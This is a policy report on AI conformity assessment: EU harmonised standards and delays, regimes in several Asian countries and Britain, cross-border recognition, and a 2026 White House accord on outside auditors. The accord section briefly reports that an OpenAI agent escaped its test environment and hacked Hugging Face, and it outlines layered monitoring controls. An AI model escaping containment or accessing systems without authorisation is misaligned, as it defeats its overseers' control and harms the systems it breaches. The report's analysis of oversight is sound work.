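EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. It went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh's catalogue of standards. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. That was almost 18 months after the original deadline.

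Until the citation, following EN 18286 gave a company no legal advantage over following its own procedures. Now it gives the company the presumption of conformity. Suppose an inspector doubts that the maker of a recruitment tool controls its software updates properly. The company can show that it followed the relevant clause of the standard, instead of having to convince the inspector that its own procedure satisfies the general wording of Article 17. The inspector would then need evidence that the company had applied the clause wrongly or that the standard itself was deficient.

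The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal provisions that the standard covers. A harmonised standard normally lists these in Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to provisions of the law. A provider can start with that annex to see which provisions the standard leaves out.

EN 18286 sets requirements for how a provider in any sector runs its organisation. A company can follow all of them and still not know whether its recruitment tool is accurate enough for Article 15, or whether its training data are representative enough for Article 10. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

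The Act is also somewhat unclear about the legal basis of the presumption. In its June 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system. That range excludes Article 17, which places a duty on the provider. However, the 2026 amendments also refer to a presumption for providers' duties, and the Commission would have had little reason to cite EN 18286 if the standard gave no presumption. A court would therefore probably accept the presumption for Article 17.

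The Commission decided that the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could not serve the same purpose. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in the meaning of risk and the purpose of their management systems. In the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, whereas an ordinary risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives. A company might reasonably regard a rare error as a small risk to its business, even though the error severely harms an applicant who loses a job because of it.

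### The standards still missing

When CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, they were still developing the rest of the set. The missing standards matter more to a tester, because they concern the AI system itself:

| Subject | Article | A question the Act leaves open for a recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | How much risk of unfair rejection is acceptable? |
| Data | 10 | How closely must the training data match the applicants? |
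| Logging | 12 | Which events must the tool record? |
| Transparency | 13 | How should the instructions report error rates? |
| Human oversight | 14 | How can the provider show that recruiters do not simply follow the score? |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Which tests must the tool pass, and with what results? |

A further standard will cover conformity assessment itself.

EN 18286 took legal effect 125 days after its formal vote ended. Using that as a rough guide, the other standards would have to finish their votes by 30 July 2027 to take effect by 2 December 2027, when the first postponed duties apply. Providers would then have no time to adapt their systems to them. A standard that skipped the vote could take effect sooner, but the Commission would still have to assess the text, and it may take longer to assess a standard on accuracy or bias than one on management procedures.

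The Commission could adopt common specifications in place of the late standards, and these would also give a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it was not planning any, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not satisfy the Act. It said it might issue guidance instead. Guidance would help providers interpret the requirements but would not give a presumption of conformity.

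### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union gave two reasons for the delay in its Digital Omnibus on AI: standards and other guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for assessment. The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties as follows:

| AI systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
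| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan for. But the duties will apply on those dates even if the standards are not ready, unless legislators postpone them again.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may never need an assessment. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. The Omnibus clarifies that a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

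This rule spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards. A company that discovers in 2028 that its recruitment tool treats older applicants unfairly might have to redesign it, and the redesign could trigger all the duties that did not apply to the original version.

Legislators moved machinery to Section B of Annex I so that the maker of an industrial robot, for example, would not have to follow two overlapping laws. The Commission must now add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can receive a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation by following the standards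 JTC 21 writes for the AI Act.

For other products, the Commission must ask the standards bodies for joint standards or similar documents that help makers comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. A maker of tumour-detection software could then work from one set of tests and documents. But joint standards have to build on the AI standards and the product standards, so they are likely to come last. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that it can limit duplicate duties.

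### What a biometric provider can do

Missing standards matter most to makers of biometric systems, who cannot assess their own products without harmonised standards or common specifications.

A company that sells software to infer callers' emotions from their voices cannot rely on EN 18286 for self-assessment, which requires standards for the system itself. If those standards are still missing on 2 December 2027, the company must use a notified body to assess any new product, even if the Commission issues guidance.

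The notified body would also lack criteria. It could examine the company's tests and run its own, but it would have to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for recognising anger in a voice, and another notified body might decide differently. Once the standards exist, the company could avoid the outside assessment. So the law requires an independent check when the criteria are weakest, which protects the public but makes the result hard to predict.

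The company's best plan depends on when the Commission cites the standards. If the Commission cites them all in March 2027, the company has about nine months to apply them and assess its own system, but if that happens in November, it has a few weeks. A cautious company would apply to a notified body well before November. If many companies do the same, the queue will grow, even if most of them turn out not to need the notified body's assessment.

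A company could also release the product before December 2027 and leave the design unchanged. This is easier for a maker of door locks than for a software company whose competitors keep improving their models.

### Why notified bodies are slow to appear

Even a skilled laboratory needs to be designated as a notified body before it can assess AI systems under the Act. Its member state must first appoint an authority, which then examines the laboratory and designates it for particular types of system. The late appointment of authorities therefore delays the notified bodies as well.

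The Omnibus created 22 codes to describe what a notified body is competent to assess. Eleven refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to types of AI technology. A body that wanted to assess the voice software would need the code for emotion recognition and probably the one for systems that process signal and audio data. The codes should keep an expert in medical images from certifying a voice system. They also make the total number of notified bodies a poor measure of capacity, since a provider needs a body with the right combination of codes.

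Legislators made designation easier for bodies that already assess products. A medical device assessor can apply once for designation under both the product law and the AI Act, where the product law allows it. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once for all of them.

Existing product assessors can also check AI systems before being designated under the Act, if authorities have already examined certain aspects of their independence and competence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end six months before the duties for AI in products begin. The article itself sets only an application deadline, so it is unclear whether an assessor still waiting for a decision in August 2028 could continue to check AI systems.

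Biometric systems have no such transitional arrangement, although the duties covering them start eight months before those for products. Only a body designated under the AI Act can assess these systems, except those used by certain public authorities.

The AI Office's new responsibility for some assessments before sale is unlikely to relieve the shortage, because the Office draws on the same pool of assessors. Among systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus excludes regulated products from the Office's remit, so the third-party assessments will mainly concern biometric systems. The Office does gain more control over quality, since it can withdraw work from a notified body that performs badly.

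### Was the delay justified?

The case for waiting is strongest where the Act requires an outside assessment. If no competent notified body is available, a maker of safe medical software cannot sell it, and patients go without a useful product because of an administrative failure. Starting on time would also have left 27 member states to interpret words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" without common standards. Large companies can more easily pay lawyers to deal with conflicting interpretations than small ones can.

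The case for delay is weaker for the seven listed fields where providers assess themselves. These providers can legally comply without a standard, and the capAI procedure showed in 2022 that a company could organise much of this work in advance. A recruitment company, for example, can test for sex discrimination and keep records without a standard from JTC 21. Defenders of the delay can reply that many companies would have had to do the work twice, first according to their own reading of the Act and again when the standards arrived, and that a duty has little effect if no authority exists to enforce it.

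The delay disadvantages people assessed with these systems before the duties apply. An applicant rejected in 2027 still has rights under discrimination and privacy law, but she may have much less evidence to use because the provider did not yet have to prepare the technical file, keep the logs or register the tool in the EU database.

The reasons for the delay would have supported a narrower one, in which legislators postponed outside assessments but kept the original start date for the basic duties to test, document and register, with lighter penalties at first. This would have been more complicated, and authorities in some countries would not have been ready to use the results. But it would have given the Commission early evidence on how companies assess themselves, which it needs to judge whether internal control works well enough.

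### Who writes the standards

The delay gave critics more time to ask who was writing the standards. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, objected that JTC 21 published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to the code of conduct, which CEN and CENELEC remind participants of at the start of each meeting. Under that code, participants agree not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information that is not in the official minutes.

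Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, relying on two judgments of the European Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that an overriding public interest justified giving the public access to such standards. The group argued that the process of writing them should be open too.

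The Commission argued that until a standard is cited in the Official Journal, drafts have no legal effect, and releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. By that reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026 and the public has a right to read it. But readers still cannot see which experts proposed a clause or what alternatives the committee rejected. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, though by then the committee has made many of its choices.

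Sources give conflicting figures on participation in JTC 21. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% came from civil society. The Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

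The two results are closer than they look. If 55% of the members were corporate, a few consultants who described themselves as independent could turn the other 45% into a majority. People who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness may also differ from those who ignore it. The Commission could not settle the matter because it holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

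Numbers are also a poor guide to influence, because a large company can pay staff to attend every meeting for years, while a charity may send one person to a few. The EU tries to narrow this gap by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year on average and cover work on all standards, not just those for AI. Of the four, Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness.

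Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban people with commercial interests, but a poor one for keeping those interests secret, since an expert can disclose an employer or client and still take part.

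In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the European Commission's president to ask for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. In the letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

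The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November and found no maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work before approving it. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions. The Ombudsman made the request public on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

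The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, so a change in the law could achieve more. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal to replace the EU's main law on standard-setting and introduce new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and supports the proposal. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so JTC 21 may finish most of its first AI standards under the existing rules.

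## How other countries combine the models (2022–2026)

Most governments outside the EU and the United States have combined elements of different approaches to checking AI. Vietnam has made conformity assessment compulsory, with earlier deadlines than the EU's postponed ones. China checks chatbots before the public can use them. South Korea and Japan rely mainly on duties or guidelines that companies apply to themselves, while Singapore and Britain are trying to build a market of private testers.

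### Vietnam: conformity assessment before the EU

The *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), passed by Vietnam's National Assembly, divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the science ministry before putting a medium- or high-risk one into service. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment before use and again after any significant change. The requirements resemble the EU's and cover risk management, data quality, technical documents, logs, human supervision and incident handling.

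In *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), Vietnam's Prime Minister listed 46 high-risk systems and the type of assessment each needs. An outside body must certify six of them. These include software that classifies people by religion so that officials can apply administrative measures to them, and surgical robots that treat patients without a health professional confirming each adjustment. Providers of the other 40 may assess their own systems or hire an assessor.

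More than half of Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems concerns aviation, and it does not include recruitment tools. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties apply only to listed systems, so the maker of a recruitment tool does not need a conformity assessment there.

Many entries apply only if no human reviews the system's output. A bank's lending software, for example, is high-risk only if it makes the final decision on large loans without independent approval by a credit officer. A bank could try to avoid the duties by having an officer approve every loan, and the authorities would have to decide whether an officer who almost always follows the software is independent. New York's bias audit law has a similar weakness, because its application depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's score.

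Most listed systems already in use in Vietnam must comply by 1 March 2027, and those in health care, education and finance by 1 September 2027. Both dates come before the EU's first deadline for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027. Vietnam may face the same shortage of assessors that led the EU to wait. In May 2026, VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) found it unclear which organisations had a licence to assess AI. In June, the government had not launched the online portal through which providers must notify it, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

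In Vietnam, a system that has not passed its assessment may not be used, and authorities can suspend systems and penalise violations. If a high-risk system causes harm, the deployer must compensate the victim even if the system passed its assessment and everyone followed the rules, with exceptions such as force majeure. The deployer can recover the money from the provider only if they have agreed to this. A hospital buying a surgical robot therefore has a reason to negotiate such an agreement and to ask for more evidence than the certificate.

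### China: numerical tests and government filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to AI that a company uses only internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. These criteria are broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

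The national committee on cybersecurity standards explained how to do the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The provider can do the work itself or hire an assessor, and has to meet numerical targets such as these:

- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
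- The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- The model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

A model that gives 90 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions would therefore pass the second test. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

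These targets give assessors a pass mark, which the EU's AI standards do not yet provide. But the score shows whether the model follows the state's content rules, some of which are political. The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", so a chatbot could lose marks for an accurate answer about Chinese politics.

The provider sends its results to the provincial branch of the regulator, which reviews them before the national office does. Officials can also test the model themselves. In practice, filing therefore works more like a request for approval than a notification. The regulator reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of 2024. If a service later breaks the rules, the authorities can order corrections or suspend it. They can also have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

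### South Korea: binding duties with voluntary certification

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) describes the country as the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive AI law. The act has separate tracks for transparency, the safety of frontier models and broader governance duties (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

Like the EU, South Korea regulates some AI by its use and some by its capability. "High-impact" AI includes systems used in hiring, lending and health care, while "high-performance" AI means models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A system that falls into both classes must meet both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

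According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the provider decides whether its system is high-impact or asks the government to confirm it. It must then manage the system's risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. No outside body has to approve the system before sale. Under the act, providers of high-impact AI need only try to obtain certification, but public bodies that use such AI must give priority to certified products. A company selling recruitment software to government agencies therefore has a commercial reason to get certified, while one that sells only to private employers may not.

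The act takes the same approach to impact assessments. The draft decree, summarised in Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*, required an assessment to identify who might be affected, which of their fundamental rights were at stake, and how large the social and economic effects on those rights might be.

Fines are low, at most 30 million won (about $20,000) according to Chambers and Partners. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a domestic representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection among the grounds for a fine. A provider that neglects its risk management would probably receive a corrective order first and pay a fine only if it ignored it.

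South Korea's government is also delaying enforcement. The International Trade Administration, a US agency that advises exporters, says the government will generally not investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that call the intended effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". This grace period cannot end before January 2027, so the act's first year will provide little evidence of how companies behave when they expect to be punished. South Korea did at least start the act's duties on time, whereas the EU postponed its own. Careful companies therefore have official guidance and a help desk while they prepare.

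### Japan: guidelines backed by publicity

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote the technology. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) describes AI as fundamental to the country's economic and social development. The law creates an AI headquarters led by the Prime Minister and contains no monetary penalties, as White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* notes.

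In Japan, companies check themselves using government guidelines. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business* sets out principles for developers, providers and business users in its main part and suggests ways to follow them in an appendix. The Japanese company TIMEWELL reports that version 1.2, published in March 2026, covers AI agents and robots for the first time. It has 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes. Like NIST's framework, the guidelines do not require companies to reach a particular score or hire an assessor.

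Under Article 16 of the law, the government analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and gives companies guidance. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that officials may publish information about a case and, if they consider it necessary, name the company. Publicity could seriously threaten a well-known bank, but it is a much weaker threat to a small foreign developer few Japanese customers know.

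The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* connects this approach to a Japanese policy called "agile governance", which is based on the idea that rigid rules made in advance will soon be obsolete. The EU's trouble with its standards supports that view. But although officials can update guidelines easily, companies can choose not to follow them, and people harmed by those companies have to rely on Japan's existing laws.

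### Singapore: pairing testers with real applications

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify in 2022. IMDA describes it as a testing framework and software toolkit that help companies be more transparent about their AI. The framework covers 11 principles, such as safety, fairness and explainability. A company can run the tests and answer the questions about its processes itself, and AI Verify sets no pass mark.

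In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot in which outside firms did the testing. The foundation's report, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and represented ten industries. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and five were for customers or other external users.

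The AI Verify Foundation required each application to be in use or intended for use, and the tester to be a different organisation from the one that had built or deployed it. The testers had to examine the application itself, including any documents and software connected to the model. The exercise did not cover whether the company followed its processes, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit concentrates on processes.

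The participants rarely found standard benchmarks useful, except for testing whether applications open to outsiders produced harmful content. Most testers used data written for their application, because a general test of medical knowledge would not show whether a hospital's chatbot followed that hospital's guidelines. They often used AI models to judge the answers, since human review alone would take too long, but found that people had to check the models' judgments.

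The pilot's report also recommends examining the steps between a question and an answer. If a chatbot gives a doctor the wrong dose, a tester who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether to fix how the model misinterpreted the question, how it found the wrong guideline or how it took the wrong dose from the right one.

IMDA turned the pilot into a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. The OECD says each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study or report. By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The latest group included an AI hiring agent and a system that matches people with jobs. The participants volunteered and usually worked with the testers, so these cases are better evidence of how to test AI than of how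 safe most AI is.

Pilot participants also asked for a way to recognise competent testers. On 14 October 2026, the foundation accredited the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that each firm is accredited only for specific kinds of test. On the same day, IMDA released a guide to testing AI agents, which advises testers to examine everything an agent does during a task as well as the result.

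The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* sets criteria for firms' technical skill, finances and capacity, and requires them to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, compared with the three years typical of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A shorter period makes sense because testing methods change so quickly. The foundation also helps accredited firms find customers, so it has a reason to accredit more firms. Its credibility will depend partly on whether it rejects weak applicants.

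No general law in Singapore requires companies to use these testers, and a bad result carries no automatic penalty. A customer can require a test in its contract, but the foundation warns that the results do not cover changes made after the test.

### Britain: existing regulators and a plan for private assurance

The British government tests frontier models through AISI but has left most other AI to existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, it asked them to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision. Each regulator uses the powers it already has, so the checks vary by sector. Software that detects tumours must meet medical device rules before it is sold. A recruitment tool needs no such approval, although the data protection regulator can investigate it and fine a company that handles applicants' data unlawfully.

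The British government wants private firms to do more of the checking of AI systems. It counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the country in 2024 and estimated that they contributed about £1 billion to the economy. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to improve their quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting firms. The government decided to start with the professionals because standards for judging the methods were still immature. It promised to bring organisations together to develop a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills, and to provide £11 million to support new assurance techniques.

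Singapore responded to the same lack of standards by accrediting firms for narrow kinds of test. This gives a buyer more specific information than a professional register would, since a qualified person may still choose a poor method. But Britain's approach could cover work that has no agreed test yet, such as judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Neither country has shown that its plan will create lasting demand, because companies can usually decline to buy a test.

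### What a company saves when it sells abroad

A company that sells the same AI system in several countries wants to avoid proving the same thing twice. Governments and standards bodies have three main ways to help, and these save different amounts of work:

| Arrangement | What it can save | What the company must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Time spent matching existing records to another framework | Fill the gaps and complete any required assessment |
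| Shared international standard | A second set of procedures or test methods | Meet each country's legal requirements |
| Mutual recognition agreement | A second assessment by a foreign body | Meet the rules that the agreement leaves in place |

### How crosswalks work, and where they are imprecise

NIST publishes crosswalks between its AI risk management framework and documents from Singapore, Japan, South Korea and ISO. The first crosswalk with Singapore dates from October 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework and The U.S* describes it as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) said the crosswalk would reduce the cost of meeting multiple requirements.

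A company that has already used AI Verify could look up an item in NIST's framework, find the corresponding items in AI Verify and reuse its records. But the matches are often loose. In its 2023 crosswalk, NIST matched one category, Govern 1, with items in nine areas of AI Verify (NIST, 2023). In the later crosswalk for generative AI, it matched four separate actions on environmental impact with a single AI Verify item, so a company that has completed that item cannot assume it has done all four (NIST, 2025).

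South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, which writes industry standards, has a guidebook on trustworthy AI with 67 items to verify. NIST (2024) links each item to the relevant parts of the American framework. In the Japanese crosswalk, NIST sometimes records "No differences noted", by which it means only that no major conceptual differences were identified.

Microsoft produced the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, using the final draft of the standard. NIST's copy matches the American framework's advice to keep an inventory of AI systems with ISO/IEC guidance on documenting data, tools, computing resources and staff. A company could document those resources well and still not know how many AI systems it uses. NIST's copy of another crosswalk, to the risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894, shows its limits more clearly by naming an ISO/IEC clause on communication and consultation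 that has no match in the American framework.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* states that listing a crosswalk does not mean NIST endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. The only entry on the EU's AI Act dates from January 2023 and concerns the draft law, so a company preparing for the Act as amended should not rely on it. NIST's planned version 2.0 could also make other crosswalks outdated if it changes or renumbers the items they refer to.

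### Shared standards

International standards can save more work than crosswalks because companies in different countries follow the same text. For example, India and the European standards bodies have both adopted ISO/IEC 42001, so a company with offices in Mumbai and Ljubljana can run one management system and have one certifier audit both offices. Customers in other countries may accept the certificate, especially if they trust the body that accredited the certifier.

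National accreditation bodies have agreed to recognise each other's work so that certifiers don't have to seek accreditation in every country. But BSI holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three national bodies, which suggests that local recognition still has commercial value.

A common testing standard could help buyers of AI systems. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and adversarial testing of generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard should make test results easier to reproduce and compare. If two countries accepted the same method, a developer could run a test once and submit the result in both, although each country might require a different score. Government institutes have worked on the same problem through joint tests since a 2024 pilot, which the Singapore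 AI Safety Institute describes in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

### Mutual recognition and Article 39

In a traditional mutual recognition agreement, each government accepts assessments by bodies in the other's territory but keeps its own product rules. If the EU and South Korea had such an agreement for AI, an approved laboratory in Seoul could assess Korean emotion recognition software against the EU's AI Act. The maker would not have to hire a European notified body, but its software would still have to meet the European requirements as well as any Korean ones.

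Some agreements go further and treat the two sides' rules as equivalent, so one assessment against either set of rules is enough for both markets. The EU and Switzerland have done this for many industrial products. This would be difficult for AI while countries disagree about which systems need an assessment.

Article 39 of the AI Act allows bodies in non-EU countries to do the work of notified bodies only if their governments have concluded an agreement with the EU. The bodies must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

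The EU has mutual recognition agreements on products with countries including Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. As of December 2026, none of these agreements appears to cover conformity assessment under the AI Act. Some cover products that may contain AI, such as radio equipment, but an American laboratory's authority to check a radio against EU rules does not automatically extend to the AI inside it. In its law, Vietnam's National Assembly "encourages" mutual recognition of assessment results but does not oblige the authorities to accept any foreign certificate.

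Without an agreement, an assessment company can still set up a subsidiary in the EU and have a member state designate it. BSI has a Dutch subsidiary that serves as a notified body for medical devices, because British bodies lost that status after Britain left the EU. This works for a large company, but a small laboratory in Singapore may not have enough European customers to justify the cost.

Even a generous mutual recognition agreement would mainly help makers of biometric systems and of products that already need assessment by a notified body. Providers that assess their own systems under the AI Act, such as makers of recruitment tools, have no outside assessment to avoid. In Vietnam, an agreement would matter most for the six types of system that require outside certification.

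### When foreign providers must follow EU law

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if people use the system's output in the EU. For example, the Act would still apply if a Portuguese employer sent job applications to an agency in Singapore that ran a recruitment tool there and returned a ranking.

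Suppose one of the five accredited firms has tested that tool for its Singaporean maker. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, the maker could put the test report in its technical file as evidence of accuracy. It would not have to repeat the test if the data suited Portuguese applicants and the tool had not changed. The maker would still have to complete the EU's internal control procedure, sign the declaration of conformity, register the tool and appoint an authorised representative in the EU. A European company importing the tool would have to verify that the maker had carried out the assessment and prepared the documents.

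Technical documentation prepared for the EU can save some work in Vietnam. Providers of medium- or high-risk systems there must prepare a file explaining how they classified the system, and Tilleke & Gibbins report that the government recognises equivalent international technical documentation for this purpose. A European maker of lending software could probably reuse much of its EU technical file. It would still have to notify the Vietnamese ministry and, if its software was on the high-risk list, name a legal contact and complete a separate conformity assessment in Vietnam.

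## Outside auditors for the largest developers (2026)

In autumn 2026, six American companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors to examine how they control their most capable AI models. No federal law requires such audits, and California's SB 53 lets developers report that no outsider took part in their risk assessments.

### The White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Later government statements name SpaceX instead of xAI, because xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments of 2023, were not among the six.

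The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
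2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that might escape from its test environment, as an OpenAI agent did before it hacked Hugging Face. The staff running the test would restrict the agent's internet access and monitor its actions. The internal team might stage an escape to test the alarm. The external auditor could repeat that exercise or review how the team ran it. If the alarm failed, the board committee would ask managers when they planned to fix it.

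The accord has no penalties. Trump called its promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that breaks its word risks bad publicity, and might also face a lawsuit if it misleads the public about its audits, since California already accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety promises. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of the four steps becoming law.

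Trump said he would appoint about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

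| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping its promises |

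The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. The commitments remain voluntary, and the last is only an aim.

A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards. An auditor hired in December may therefore not know which standards it will apply. It could usefully spend the first month criticising the draft standards, but it might then have to judge controls it had helped to design.

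The wording changed between September and December. In the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is the job of the first layer, so if the auditor does it too, someone else should check the auditor's monitoring. The statement uses the same phrase for the internal team, so it is unclear whether that team will run the controls or check them.

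### What the companies have not settled

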